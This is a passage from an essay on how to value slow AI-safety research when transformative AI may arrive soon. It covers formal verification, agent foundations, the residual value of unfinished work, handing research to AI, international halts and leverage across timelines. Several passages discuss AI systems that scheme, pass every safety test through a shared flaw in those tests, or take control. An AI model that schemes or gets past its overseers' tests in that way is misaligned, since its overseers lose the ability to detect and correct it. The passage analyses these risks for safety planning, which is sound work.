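Some researchers who value formal verification still doubt that it can deliver what its supporters promise. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favours including formal verification in a portfolio of approaches but says that many papers substantially over-claim.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) makes the most detailed objection. Dickson argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols, but that their proofs about the physical world apply only to rough approximations of it. For example, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce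 the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Living things are far harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, a verifier would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed data about the body, which would be extremely hard to collect.

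A commenter under the essay replies that useful guarantees can be much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The guarantee requires defining those pathogens, but not simulating a human body. The reply only partly succeeds. A machine that blocks known pathogens might still make a new one, and Dickson's objection applies in full to another proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI that would limit the risk from any DNA sequence.

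Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer for systems that involve people. The world model can allow a wide range of behaviour rather than predict what a person will do, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe whatever the person does within that range. But a wider range leaves fewer useful actions that the verifier can prove safe.

Dickson also thinks AI will probably help with proofs, but doesn't expect it to transform modelling and specification until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Dickson reasons that human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, and an AGI would amount to more experts of the same kind.

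This argument underestimates how much extra work AGI could do. In the earlier example of Cotton-Barratt's model, where a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within a 10,000-fold range, increasing total effort from the minimum to a thousand times the minimum raises the chance of success from zero to 75 per cent. Dickson's argument is stronger where progress depends on measurements, because a million extra experts might still have to wait for the same laboratory results.

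Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models by pointing out that a dangerous AI would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. If it can do that, accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that they will be ready in time, since the first AI able to build one might also be the first that needs a gatekeeper.

Dickson and the redirected ARIA programme now agree more than the original debate suggests. Dickson expects software verification to remain worthwhile, especially for AI that runs power plants and water systems. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which software with verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where formal guarantees are most likely to work but provide the least evidence about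 whether an AI's own goals are safe.

### Persuading developers to accept a gatekeeper

Cheaper proofs should make gatekeepers more attractive. Developers must repeat expensive safety tests for every new model, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that developers could reuse specifications and verification methods at much lower cost.

The larger cost is the value of what the gatekeeper would stop the AI from doing. Even by the optimistic figures in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, safeguarded AI would earn 20 per cent of the profit of unconstrained AI. No company will readily give up the other 80 per cent if its competitors can keep it, however cheap the proofs are.

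In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as American law requires them for medicines. Until developers could meet that requirement, the law would be a ban on AGI, which might itself reduce the risk but would be much harder to pass than a standard they could meet.

An international agreement also needs a way to check that everyone complies. Dalrymple and colleagues hope countries that distrust one another could check each other's certificates, and note that verification made several nuclear treaties possible. Dickson replies that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system the proof describes. Inspectors would need continuous access to a company's hardware and code, which the company would be reluctant to give. Ammann also treats this as unsolved, and is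 looking for ways to show that a proof applies to a particular system without revealing the system's secrets.

Laws, inspections and negotiations add to the lead time. If they took five years after ten years of research, the chance of being in time would fall from 66 to 49 per cent on Ord's forecast, and from 33 to 21 per cent on Kokotajlo's. Governments could start some of this work before the research is finished, but they have less reason to do so while nobody can show them a working gatekeeper.

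### Mathematical theories of agents

Some theorists want to understand mathematically what it means for an AI to have goals and beliefs, before anyone tries to prove that those goals are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led this work for many years under the name "agent foundations". The institute studied how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it is thinking about and can't work out every consequence of what it knows.

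One result from 2016 was logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If the probabilities were prices in a betting market, no trader with an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but the result gave a precise meaning to reasonable uncertainty about mathematics.

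In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It made policy its first priority, with the aim of an international halt, followed by public communication and then research. Its pessimism was partly about technical difficulty. In 2020 it had already reported that a set of research projects begun in 2017 had largely failed. An evaluator who bases a low chance of success on MIRI's judgement should not reduce it again for lateness, because that judgement already accounts for timing.

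MIRI's decision is weaker evidence against theory than it may seem. A small organisation has to decide where its next year of work will do the most good, and theory can come second and still have value. A successful halt would also make theory more valuable, because a delay of many years would make slow research much more likely to arrive in time. Somebody would have to do that research during the delay, and mathematicians are not always well suited to policy work in the meantime.

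Some theorists were also more optimistic about finishing. In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the foundations of agency, gave his alignment plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate for AGI's arrival was only 10 to 15 years away. Others hope to hand unfinished theory to AI researchers.

Parts of a theory can also be useful before the whole is complete. The approach in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis required a way to combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Computer scientists had developed a suitable mathematical structure, and AI safety theorists, including Vanessa Kosoy, had independently found almost the same one. ARIA's researchers could use that structure in tools for power grids or software even if nobody ever completes a theory of agents.

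## What research is worth if it is unfinished at the deadline

Someone may still be able to use half a theory or an incomplete set of measurements from a programme that misses its deadline. Discounting the programme's value by the chance that it finishes late leaves this partial work out. If a programme will probably be late, the value of the partial work can matter more than the small chance of finishing in time.

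### The residual fraction

Let P be the on-time probability, and let r be the residual fraction, the average share of its full value that a programme keeps if it misses the deadline. Expected value is then proportional to

P + r(1 − P)

This expression replaces P in the expected-value product. If P is 5 per cent and r is zero, the programme keeps 5 per cent of its value. If r is 10 per cent, it keeps 14.5 per cent, almost three times as much.

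The table shows the share of its value a programme keeps at three probabilities of finishing on time. Two of these are for the example programme with a ten-year plan, which has a 38 per cent chance of finishing on time under Ord's forecast and a 15 per cent chance under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast.

| On-time probability | r = 0 | r = 3% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38% | 39.9% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
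| 15% | 15% | 17.6% | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 33.5% |

If the programme is worth nothing when unfinished at the deadline, its expected value is two and a half times as high on Ord's forecast as on Kokotajlo's. If it keeps 30 per cent of its full value when unfinished, the ratio falls to 1.4, so the disagreement about timelines matters less.

A residual can also change which project is better. In the invented example of a long shot worth 1,000 units, the modest project was clearly better when the long shot had a 10 per cent chance of being on time. A residual above about 14 per cent would reverse that.

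The residual must measure the difference the unfinished work makes. If AI would have produced the same theory in an afternoon, the human version adds nothing, however good it is. The residual can even be negative. Benson-Tilsen objects to emulation research on the grounds that a half-finished project would help developers build dangerous AI. If a programme has a 5 per cent chance of being on time, a residual of −6 per cent would make the whole effort harmful in expectation.

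### Handing unfinished work to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that people should keep working even on theories that would take them decades to make practical. Once AI can do alignment research, people can direct it only towards ideas they understand well enough to describe. Any progress before then gives them more directions to choose from and lets them write clearer instructions. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The argument holds even if transformative AI is certain to come soon. Nesov thinks it applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because research on interpreting or controlling language models is more likely to have short-term uses anyway.

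Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude working on how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The AI researchers reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. So a rough hint from a person was useful, although a detailed workflow made the results worse.

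Chen, Wen and Kirchner made a more direct comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on how to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI started from one of these ideas in each of 30 runs and chose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

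Every run began with a survey of the published literature, so the comparison shows only that one more idea adds little for an AI that has already read everyone else's, not that the residual is near zero. People had also chosen the benchmarks the AI used to measure its success. Neither experiment tested a field without such benchmarks, such as agent foundations, where an AI could not make progress by trial and error and human direction might matter much more.

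Somebody also has to use computing power to develop the theory. One commenter under Nesov's essay says that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce will probably never pursue it, and the earlier work will have been wasted. Another replies that outsiders can do the research themselves as long as one leading company sells access to its models. But a third suggests that once progress accelerates, a company 90 days behind could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4, so outsiders with slightly older models might be unable to do the work.

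Ajeya Cotra, who used to run technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, discussed the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects access to stay fairly open when AI first begins to automate AI research, but she is unsure what will happen later. She thinks that if the companies' plans to use AI for safety fail, the most likely reason is that they didn't redirect enough of it to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 to safety, and an obscure theory would have to compete for a share of those 100. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives the example of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of uncertainty. Even if it were the best route to alignment, companies would be very unlikely to devote their whole automated research budget to it.

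If AI systems finished the research, people might be unable to judge the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain on fuzzy tasks tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Much of agent foundations is fuzzy, because researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Earlier human work may help, because people who have worked on a problem themselves have a better chance of spotting a bad answer to it.

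The earlier work could also send the AI in the wrong direction. A few years ago, many researchers joined the effort to understand the inner workings of neural networks. They could often explain 40 to 60 per cent of some behaviour, which looked impressive, but the important part may have been in the last few per cent. *Desiderata* notes that the field corrected itself partly because other researchers objected. AI could extend a mistaken idea much faster than people could object to it. Chen and colleagues told their AI researchers to abandon a human idea if another clearly did better after a fair trial, but this safeguard needs a reliable score.

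Finally, theorists could do other work instead. A critic in the discussion of Nesov's essay estimates that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and would prefer work on existing models or on policy. The critic also suspects that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. But if research that misses the deadline keeps 10 per cent of its value, a programme with a 5 per cent chance of being on time is worth nearly three times as much as it would be if late work were worthless. The critic may still be right about priorities, because work that pays off within months keeps almost all of its value.

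Together, these doubts bring the figure below 10 per cent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is trustworthy enough, a 30 per cent chance that somebody then spends serious computing power on the theory, and that the human start adds 20 per cent of the programme's full value. Multiplying these gives a residual of 3 per cent. That raises the total for the 5 per cent programme by more than half, which is useful but far less than a tripling. The 20 per cent is the hardest of these guesses to check.

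### Later deadlines

Research that is unfinished when the first transformative AI arrives might be done in time to help align later systems. The first system could automate much of the economy, or much of AI research, and still be too weak to take control. In that case, people could influence how developers align its successors.

AI companies hope to use such a sequence deliberately. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, people first confirm that an initial AI, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The gap in ability between successive agents has to stay small, so that each can do the research its successor requires. Every new agent brings a new deadline. If people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control at each step, they have a 59 per cent chance of still having it after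 five steps.

The value of unfinished research depends first on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI that can automate research leads to superintelligence. Cotra thinks the plan to use AI for safety research needs a period of at least six months to a year in which AI is very useful for that research and not yet uncontrollable, and people have to notice the period approaching. If AI goes from a threshold of general ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, unfinished research has no later deadline to meet. The order in which AI gains abilities also matters, because AI might become brilliant at AI research while staying poor at everything else, including safety research, until very late.

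Cotra's default expectation is about 12 months. That may be too short for deep theory even with plenty of AI, because each insight may depend on the one before. A hundred AI researchers can look for the next step in parallel, but none can start on the fourth step before someone finds the third. Suppose a theory needs five steps and each takes AI three months. The work would take 15 months and miss the deadline. If people had already found the first step, AI could finish in 12 months, and if they had found the first two, it could finish in nine.

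The other requirement is control over the first systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that for people to hand over nearly all the work, the AIs must not be scheming, and must be wise and good at conceptual work that is confusing and that nobody can check. They need not be perfect, because sufficiently good AIs would improve the alignment and wisdom of the next generation. The essay recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than necessary, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. It tentatively estimates that such AIs, given a good start and about a month's lead over competitors and other dangers, would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks.

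Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people would know whether they had made a good start. Safety assessments combine many pieces of evidence, which may share a flaw. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being a schemer, and each of ten tests would catch a schemer half the time. If the tests are independent, an AI that passes all ten has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a schemer. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one shared mistake lets schemers pass every test, that figure rises to about 9 per cent. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here the developer might have released a misaligned AI by then.

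An unfinished human theory matters if the first AIs are honest but lack a definition or a method of checking that people have already found. If the AIs can align their successors without help, they don't need the theory, and if they are secretly hostile, nobody can safely use them to complete it. To estimate the residual value of slow research, an evaluator therefore has to estimate the chance that the AIs are honest but need this help, which will be lower than the chance that takeoff goes well.

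### A long halt

A long international halt could give even a twenty-year programme time to finish. MIRI has proposed one because it believes catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would monitor training above 10²² operations, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

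The coalition would also restrict research on better AI algorithms. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so without such limits home computers would eventually become dangerous. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require alignment researchers to have a several-year record of solving problems in their field and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

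Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not yet exist. The agreement could also fail after it began, because of secret projects or countries that stayed outside it.

Strictly, a halt moves the deadline, so its effect belongs in P, not r. An evaluator whose forecast already allows for a long halt would count it twice by also including it in r.

It also matters whether the research has to start before the halt. Suppose a programme needs 20 years of work in a fixed order, and a halt has a constant 5 per cent hazard of collapsing each year. If the work begins when the halt does, it has a 37 per cent chance of finishing before the halt collapses. If researchers have already done three years of it, the chance is 43 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that governments agree to such a halt, the halt adds 4.3 percentage points to the programme's chance of finishing on time.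 The early start accounts for only 0.6 of those points, because a funder who waited for the halt before starting would still get the other 3.7.

The early start is worth even less if the work is easy to divide. Suppose ten people work for three years before a halt, and a thousand people join the programme once the halt begins. If the work divides perfectly, the thousand could repeat those 30 researcher-years in 11 days. But if each result depends on the one before, the early work may save the programme a full three years. *A note about differential technological development* argues that alignment as a whole is limited by work that must be done in sequence, which would favour starting theory now and leaving large sets of parallel experiments until later.

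There are other reasons not to wait. New researchers need people to train them, and a field that has already solved some problems could meet the conditions for ending the halt sooner. Some work might also become harder, because the proposed restrictions could extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and research on making brain-like AGI safe may be hard to separate from research on building it.

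Cotra would prefer a gradual transition over a halt followed by a sudden restart. If AI would otherwise go from automating research to vastly superhuman ability in one year, she would like people to spread that progress over 10 or 20 years, using AI for safety work at every stage. This would suit programmes that can make good use of AI. The halt MIRI proposes, which would come before AI can automate AI research, would mainly help programmes that can advance without AI.

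### Different programmes and what to finish first

Research on formal guarantees is the best candidate for handing off to AI, because AI is already good at proofs. A good specification written today could be useful as soon as AI can do the remaining work. People can also settle which risks are acceptable before then, so that debate would not delay the work.

Mathematical theories of agents are harder to hand over to AI. *Desiderata* points out that they have central problems that researchers must solve before moving on, so adding more AI agents helps less than it would with ordinary experiments. Theorists can improve the odds by separating out smaller questions. AI could start on those once it can reliably do a few hours' worth of human work, long before it could replace a theorist. A long halt would also help, because an early start saves the most time on this kind of work.

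Safety research for brain-like AGI benefits most from later deadlines, because people may still need it after language models have transformed the economy. Handing the unfinished research to language models would help it less if they remain mere tools, as Byrnes expects.

The value of work on brain emulation and human enhancement depends largely on a halt to AI development. Binder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation now would save only 0.3 months after AGI, which implies that unfinished emulation work would be worth very little if handed over to AI. AI cannot shorten an enhanced child's upbringing, but an early start counts in full, because children born five years before a halt are already five when it begins.

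Some results from any of these programmes will last better than others. One commenter on Nesov's essay would prioritise ways of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the emphasis on verification. When their AI researchers optimised a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the team used three to five benchmarks for each failure and kept another hidden. Building such a set for a fuzzy problem could take people years of argument. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, because the answers are known but the AI has not seen them. Theorists could prepare for this by keeping full records of how they solved a problem, including failed attempts.

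Engineering can often wait. Another commenter recommends delaying projects that consist mostly of engineering until AI has made it cheap.

Data collection that takes years should start early. A commenter gives the example of research on ageing, which mostly means observing very slow changes, so each extra year of records gives a future AI more to work with. Cotra adds that physical infrastructure and public agreement also take a long time. An idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI may need years of discussion before leaders consider it a real option. On Binder's schedule, though, brain scans from the 2020s would save little time, because a new scan would take only months after AGI.

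## Whether long-timeline worlds deserve extra weight

So far, we have weighted each possible arrival date for transformative AI by its probability. That is right only if success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. A year of research might do far more good, or far less, if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. This matters a great deal for slow programmes, because nearly all their chance of finishing in time comes from worlds where AI arrives late.

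### Adding leverage to the sum

If scenario i has probability pᵢ and leverage Lᵢ (the good that a unit of effort does there), and the programme has a chance Tᵢ of finishing in time there, the programme's value is proportional to

Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ · Tᵢ

An evaluator can turn this into a discount by dividing it by Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ, the value of a similar project that would be on time in every scenario. The result is a leverage-weighted on-time probability, which equals the ordinary on-time probability if leverage is the same in every scenario.

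In the earlier example of equally likely fast and slow worlds, a twenty-year programme has a 28 per cent chance of being on time. Weighting each world by how much good effort does there raises the figure to 37 per cent if effort does twice as much good in the slow world, and lowers it to 18 per cent if effort does twice as much good in the fast world.

L has to describe the good the work would do if it were ready. T already covers whether there is time to finish it. People often cite that time as a reason slow projects have more leverage on long timelines, but including it in L as well would count it twice.

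### How many other people will work on the problem

One person's year of work on making AI safe will probably matter more if AI arrives soon, when only the people working today will have had a chance to contribute, than if it arrives decades from now, after many others have joined them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turned this neglectedness argument into a formula, using Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model of research, in which an extra unit of effort is worth less the more effort the problem will receive.

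Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. "Early" AI meant AI within 20 years, and "later" AI meant 20 to 70 years away. By the median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. The value of work aimed at early AI, relative to work aimed at later AI, was therefore

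0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Cotton-Barratt also tried a growth model, in which work attracts more work. Someone who adds 1 per cent to the total effort today leaves it 1 per cent higher for good, however large the field becomes. Adding 1 per cent takes less work when a problem has received little, and the median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. The value of work on early AI relative to later AI then falls to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

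These ratios include the probabilities. Without them, early AI has 15 times the leverage of later AI in the basic formula and 3 times in the growth model. Later AI came out ahead in the growth model only because the researchers thought it more than four times as likely. Even in Ord's forecast, AI before 2035 is now about as likely as AI in the following 50 years. But the inputs are weak, because only five people estimated how much more work the later problem would receive, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

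The growth model suits some long-shot research better than the basic formula does, because an early contributor may help found a field. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Neglectedness also depends on what other people choose to work on. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on early AI, not just hedging against it. If so, programmes aimed at later AI may be short of people now, even if later AI will eventually attract more attention.

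There is a simple argument for postponing work on scenarios where AI arrives late. Suppose 100 people work on safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 20. If they divide their time equally for the first decade, the early scenario gets 500 person-years of work, while the late one gets 500 in that decade and another 1,000 in the next. To give both scenarios the same total, all 100 people would have to ignore the late one for the first ten years. This argument works only if the work for the late scenario can be divided among people and doesn't require fifteen years of sequential steps.

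### Influence and knowledge

In November 2020, Kokotajlo's timelines were getting shorter, and he asked whether this should change his priorities. The answers to his post *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020) cover most of the arguments people still use.

One reason to favour short timelines was that people in the AI safety community already worked at the leading companies and could influence them, whereas a less sympathetic company or a government might be in charge later. Kokotajlo guessed that if transformative AI came within seven years, there was a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would build it, a 20 per cent chance that DeepMind would and a 40 per cent chance that somebody else would. Anthropic, now one of the leaders, was founded the following year. Its founders came from OpenAI and cared a lot about safety, so the forecast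 was more accurate about the kind of people in charge than about which company they would run.

The risk of war or other catastrophe is also a reason to give more weight to short timelines, because each year of waiting is another chance for something to ruin long-term plans. Growing savings favour long timelines, but only weakly if the field lacks good ideas more than money. Knowledge grows too, though this may not help as much as it seems. People already know roughly what AI will look like if it is near, but if it is far off, they may need years of progress just to learn as much about it.

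Safety work could also become neglected again on very long timelines. If AI progress stalled for years, people might dismiss those who had warned about it and stop working on safety, which would leave few programmes still running.

Leverage also differs from person to person. One participant in the discussion expected to have by far the most influence in worlds where a new insight drives AI progress, because technical problems seemed easier to solve than social ones, and many theorists could expect the same.

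Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar considerations. In favour of working on long timelines, many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later, and a future US government may be more open to regulation. In favour of short timelines, plans for the near future rest on better predictions, and it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse. Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, which is early 2033 on Ord's forecast and early 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast.

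Focusing on either date would ignore the 70 per cent probability that lies beyond it, and slow research gets most of its value from those later timelines. Delaney accepts that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, adds a consideration mostly missing from the older lists. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives.

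They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Progress will then be very fast, leaving little time to use AI for safety work. If it comes by the end of 2035, society will have had a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026, and China may have taken the lead. If it comes by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and people may have longer to use human-level AI for safety work.

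In each scenario, effort can do good in two ways:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. A value of 1 is close to the best achievable future, and 0 is as bad as a takeover. In each cell, Taylor's estimate comes before MacAskill's.

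| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reach good conclusions and can act on them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
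| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's published factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this does not change the order.

Both think the future would be best if AI research were automated in 2035. They rate 2027 lower mainly because rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower mainly because China is more likely to lead, and MacAskill puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50 per cent under Chinese dominance, against 10 to 20 per cent under American dominance. Their absolute estimates of the future's value differ about fivefold for 2027, largely because MacAskill has a stricter idea of good values, but they differ much less on how the dates compare with one another.

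The value for 2035 is 29 per cent higher than for 2027 on Taylor's figures and 54 per cent higher on MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures or 1.54 on MacAskill's. To prefer 2045 over 2035, they would need a reduction at least 58 to 93 per cent larger in 2045. These thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is.

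MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass the test for 2027, since skilled people will be scarcer than money on short timelines. They advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on dates nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. For work on trajectory impact, such as preventing coups or improving public reasoning, they tentatively favour 2045, because takeover is less likely by default on long timelines and improvements to the future are therefore more likely to matter.

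The authors call several of the estimates "illegible guesses" and warn that on another day they could easily have rated the future highest on short timelines. They consider the general method more important than the numbers. The method does hold up, but a ratio of 1.3 to 1.9 is small compared with the other terms in the sum, since the chance of finishing a slow programme in time can differ between scenarios by a factor of ten or more.

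### Playing to your outs

Some people prefer to plan for long timelines because short ones look hopeless. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a phrase from card games such as Magic, where "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly. That player should play as if an out will turn up, because nothing else can change the result. By this reasoning, if humanity can survive only when AI comes late, people should plan as if it will come late.

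Kokotajlo used similar reasoning in the 2020 discussion about "warning shots", smaller accidents that might alert people to the danger. If the chance of success was 1 per cent without them and 10 per cent with them, he thought he would probably do more good by concentrating on worlds that had them. Garfinkel makes the general case in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*. Nothing people do changes the outcome in "bumper" scenarios, where they are safe, or "waterfall" scenarios, where they are doomed. He therefore argues that people working on safety should mostly assume they are in a "tightrope" scenario, where their efforts can make a difference.

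A logistic curve shows how far this reasoning goes. Let x be the log odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The chance of success is then

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This curve is S-shaped. Work that raises x by a small amount raises the chance of success, s, by that amount times s(1 − s). This product is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and very small when either is almost certain. In Kokotajlo's example, the product is 0.0099 without warning shots and 0.09 with them. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about nine times as much in worlds with warning shots, and he should concentrate on those worlds unless they are less than a ninth as likely as worlds without.

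| Outlook | Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | Leverage of late AI relative to early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pessimistic | 1% | 20% | 16 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Balanced | 35% | 65% | 1 |
| Optimistic | 60% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Very optimistic | 80% | 95% | 0.3 |

Late AI is safer in every row of the table, but only pessimists should give it extra weight for that reason. Optimists should give it less, because late AI will probably turn out well without their help. Delaney calls the optimists' approach "firefighting": if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines.

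The effect can be large. Someone with the very pessimistic outlook who thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving late should plan as if the chance were 80 per cent. That figure falls to about 45 per cent if the same work moves the log odds only a fifth as much in the late world because the field will be larger by then.

### When the argument assumes a convenient world

This reasoning changes how much weight a scenario gets in a plan, not how likely the scenario is. Someone who thinks early AI is four times as likely as late AI might still give late AI 80 per cent of the weight in their plan, but they have to give the four-to-one odds when advising a government or their own family.

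The curve also limits how unlikely a scenario can be and still outweigh all the others. If the chance of success is 1 per cent elsewhere, no scenario can have more than about 25 times as much leverage as the rest, so one with less than about a 4 per cent chance of occurring can't outweigh them, however promising it would be. Adding assumptions can easily push a scenario below that limit. A plan might need AI to be late, governments to co-operate and companies to wait for the results. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance, all three hold only 2.7 per cent of the time. Assuming that the research will succeed would also be a mistake, because the chance of technical success is already a separate factor in the programme's value.

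Ladish makes a similar point and says people should not condition on "some particular unlikely clever scheme working". Card players know which cards are in the deck, but nobody has such a list for AI, so playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them.

Pessimistic estimates also need a margin of error. Suppose someone puts the chance of success with early AI at 1 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 50 per cent. The average leverage of early AI is then more than three times as high, and the advantage of late AI in the very pessimistic row drops from 16 to about 5. People who are sure that early AI is hopeless can easily give up on the situations where their help would matter most.

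Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tested a similar bet on long timelines. In their model, a funder divides money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of how prepared the field is when AI arrives. A funder who expects AI soon but thinks success is hopeless if it arrives early might save for the worlds where it comes later.

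Saving in this way was usually a mistake. With a hard problem and a median arrival date of 2030, the recommended spending was usually about 35 per cent of the money each year, the highest rate among the main scenarios. Saving was the better choice only when the chance of success started low but rose steeply at a level of preparedness that the field could reach within a few decades, other catastrophes were unlikely, and influence over developers stayed affordable or mattered little. These results rest on the authors' guesses about the inputs, and the model treats research as a stock that grows with spending, so it does not represent a programme that needs twenty years whatever the budget. Still, such a programme resembles the savings in the model because both are worth little if AI comes early.

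### Slow research against takeover

MacAskill and Taylor give conflicting advice for long-shot alignment research. They think work to prevent a takeover, which is the aim of this research, has the most leverage on short timelines for people who can start now. But they also say that strategies that take a long time to pay off are most valuable on long timelines. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord grants that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects the advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

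We can resolve the conflict for a particular programme by calculating the weighted sum. If the earlier example programme, which has a ten-year plan, starts now, it has almost no chance of finishing by the end of 2027, a 17 per cent chance by the end of 2035 and a 49 per cent chance by the end of 2045. If the three scenarios are equally likely and leverage is ignored, its on-time probability is 22 per cent. The table shows how this figure changes when each scenario is also weighted by leverage, defined as the value of the future multiplied by the risk reduction that the same effort would achieve in that scenario.

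| Assumption about risk reduction | With Taylor's values | With MacAskill's values |
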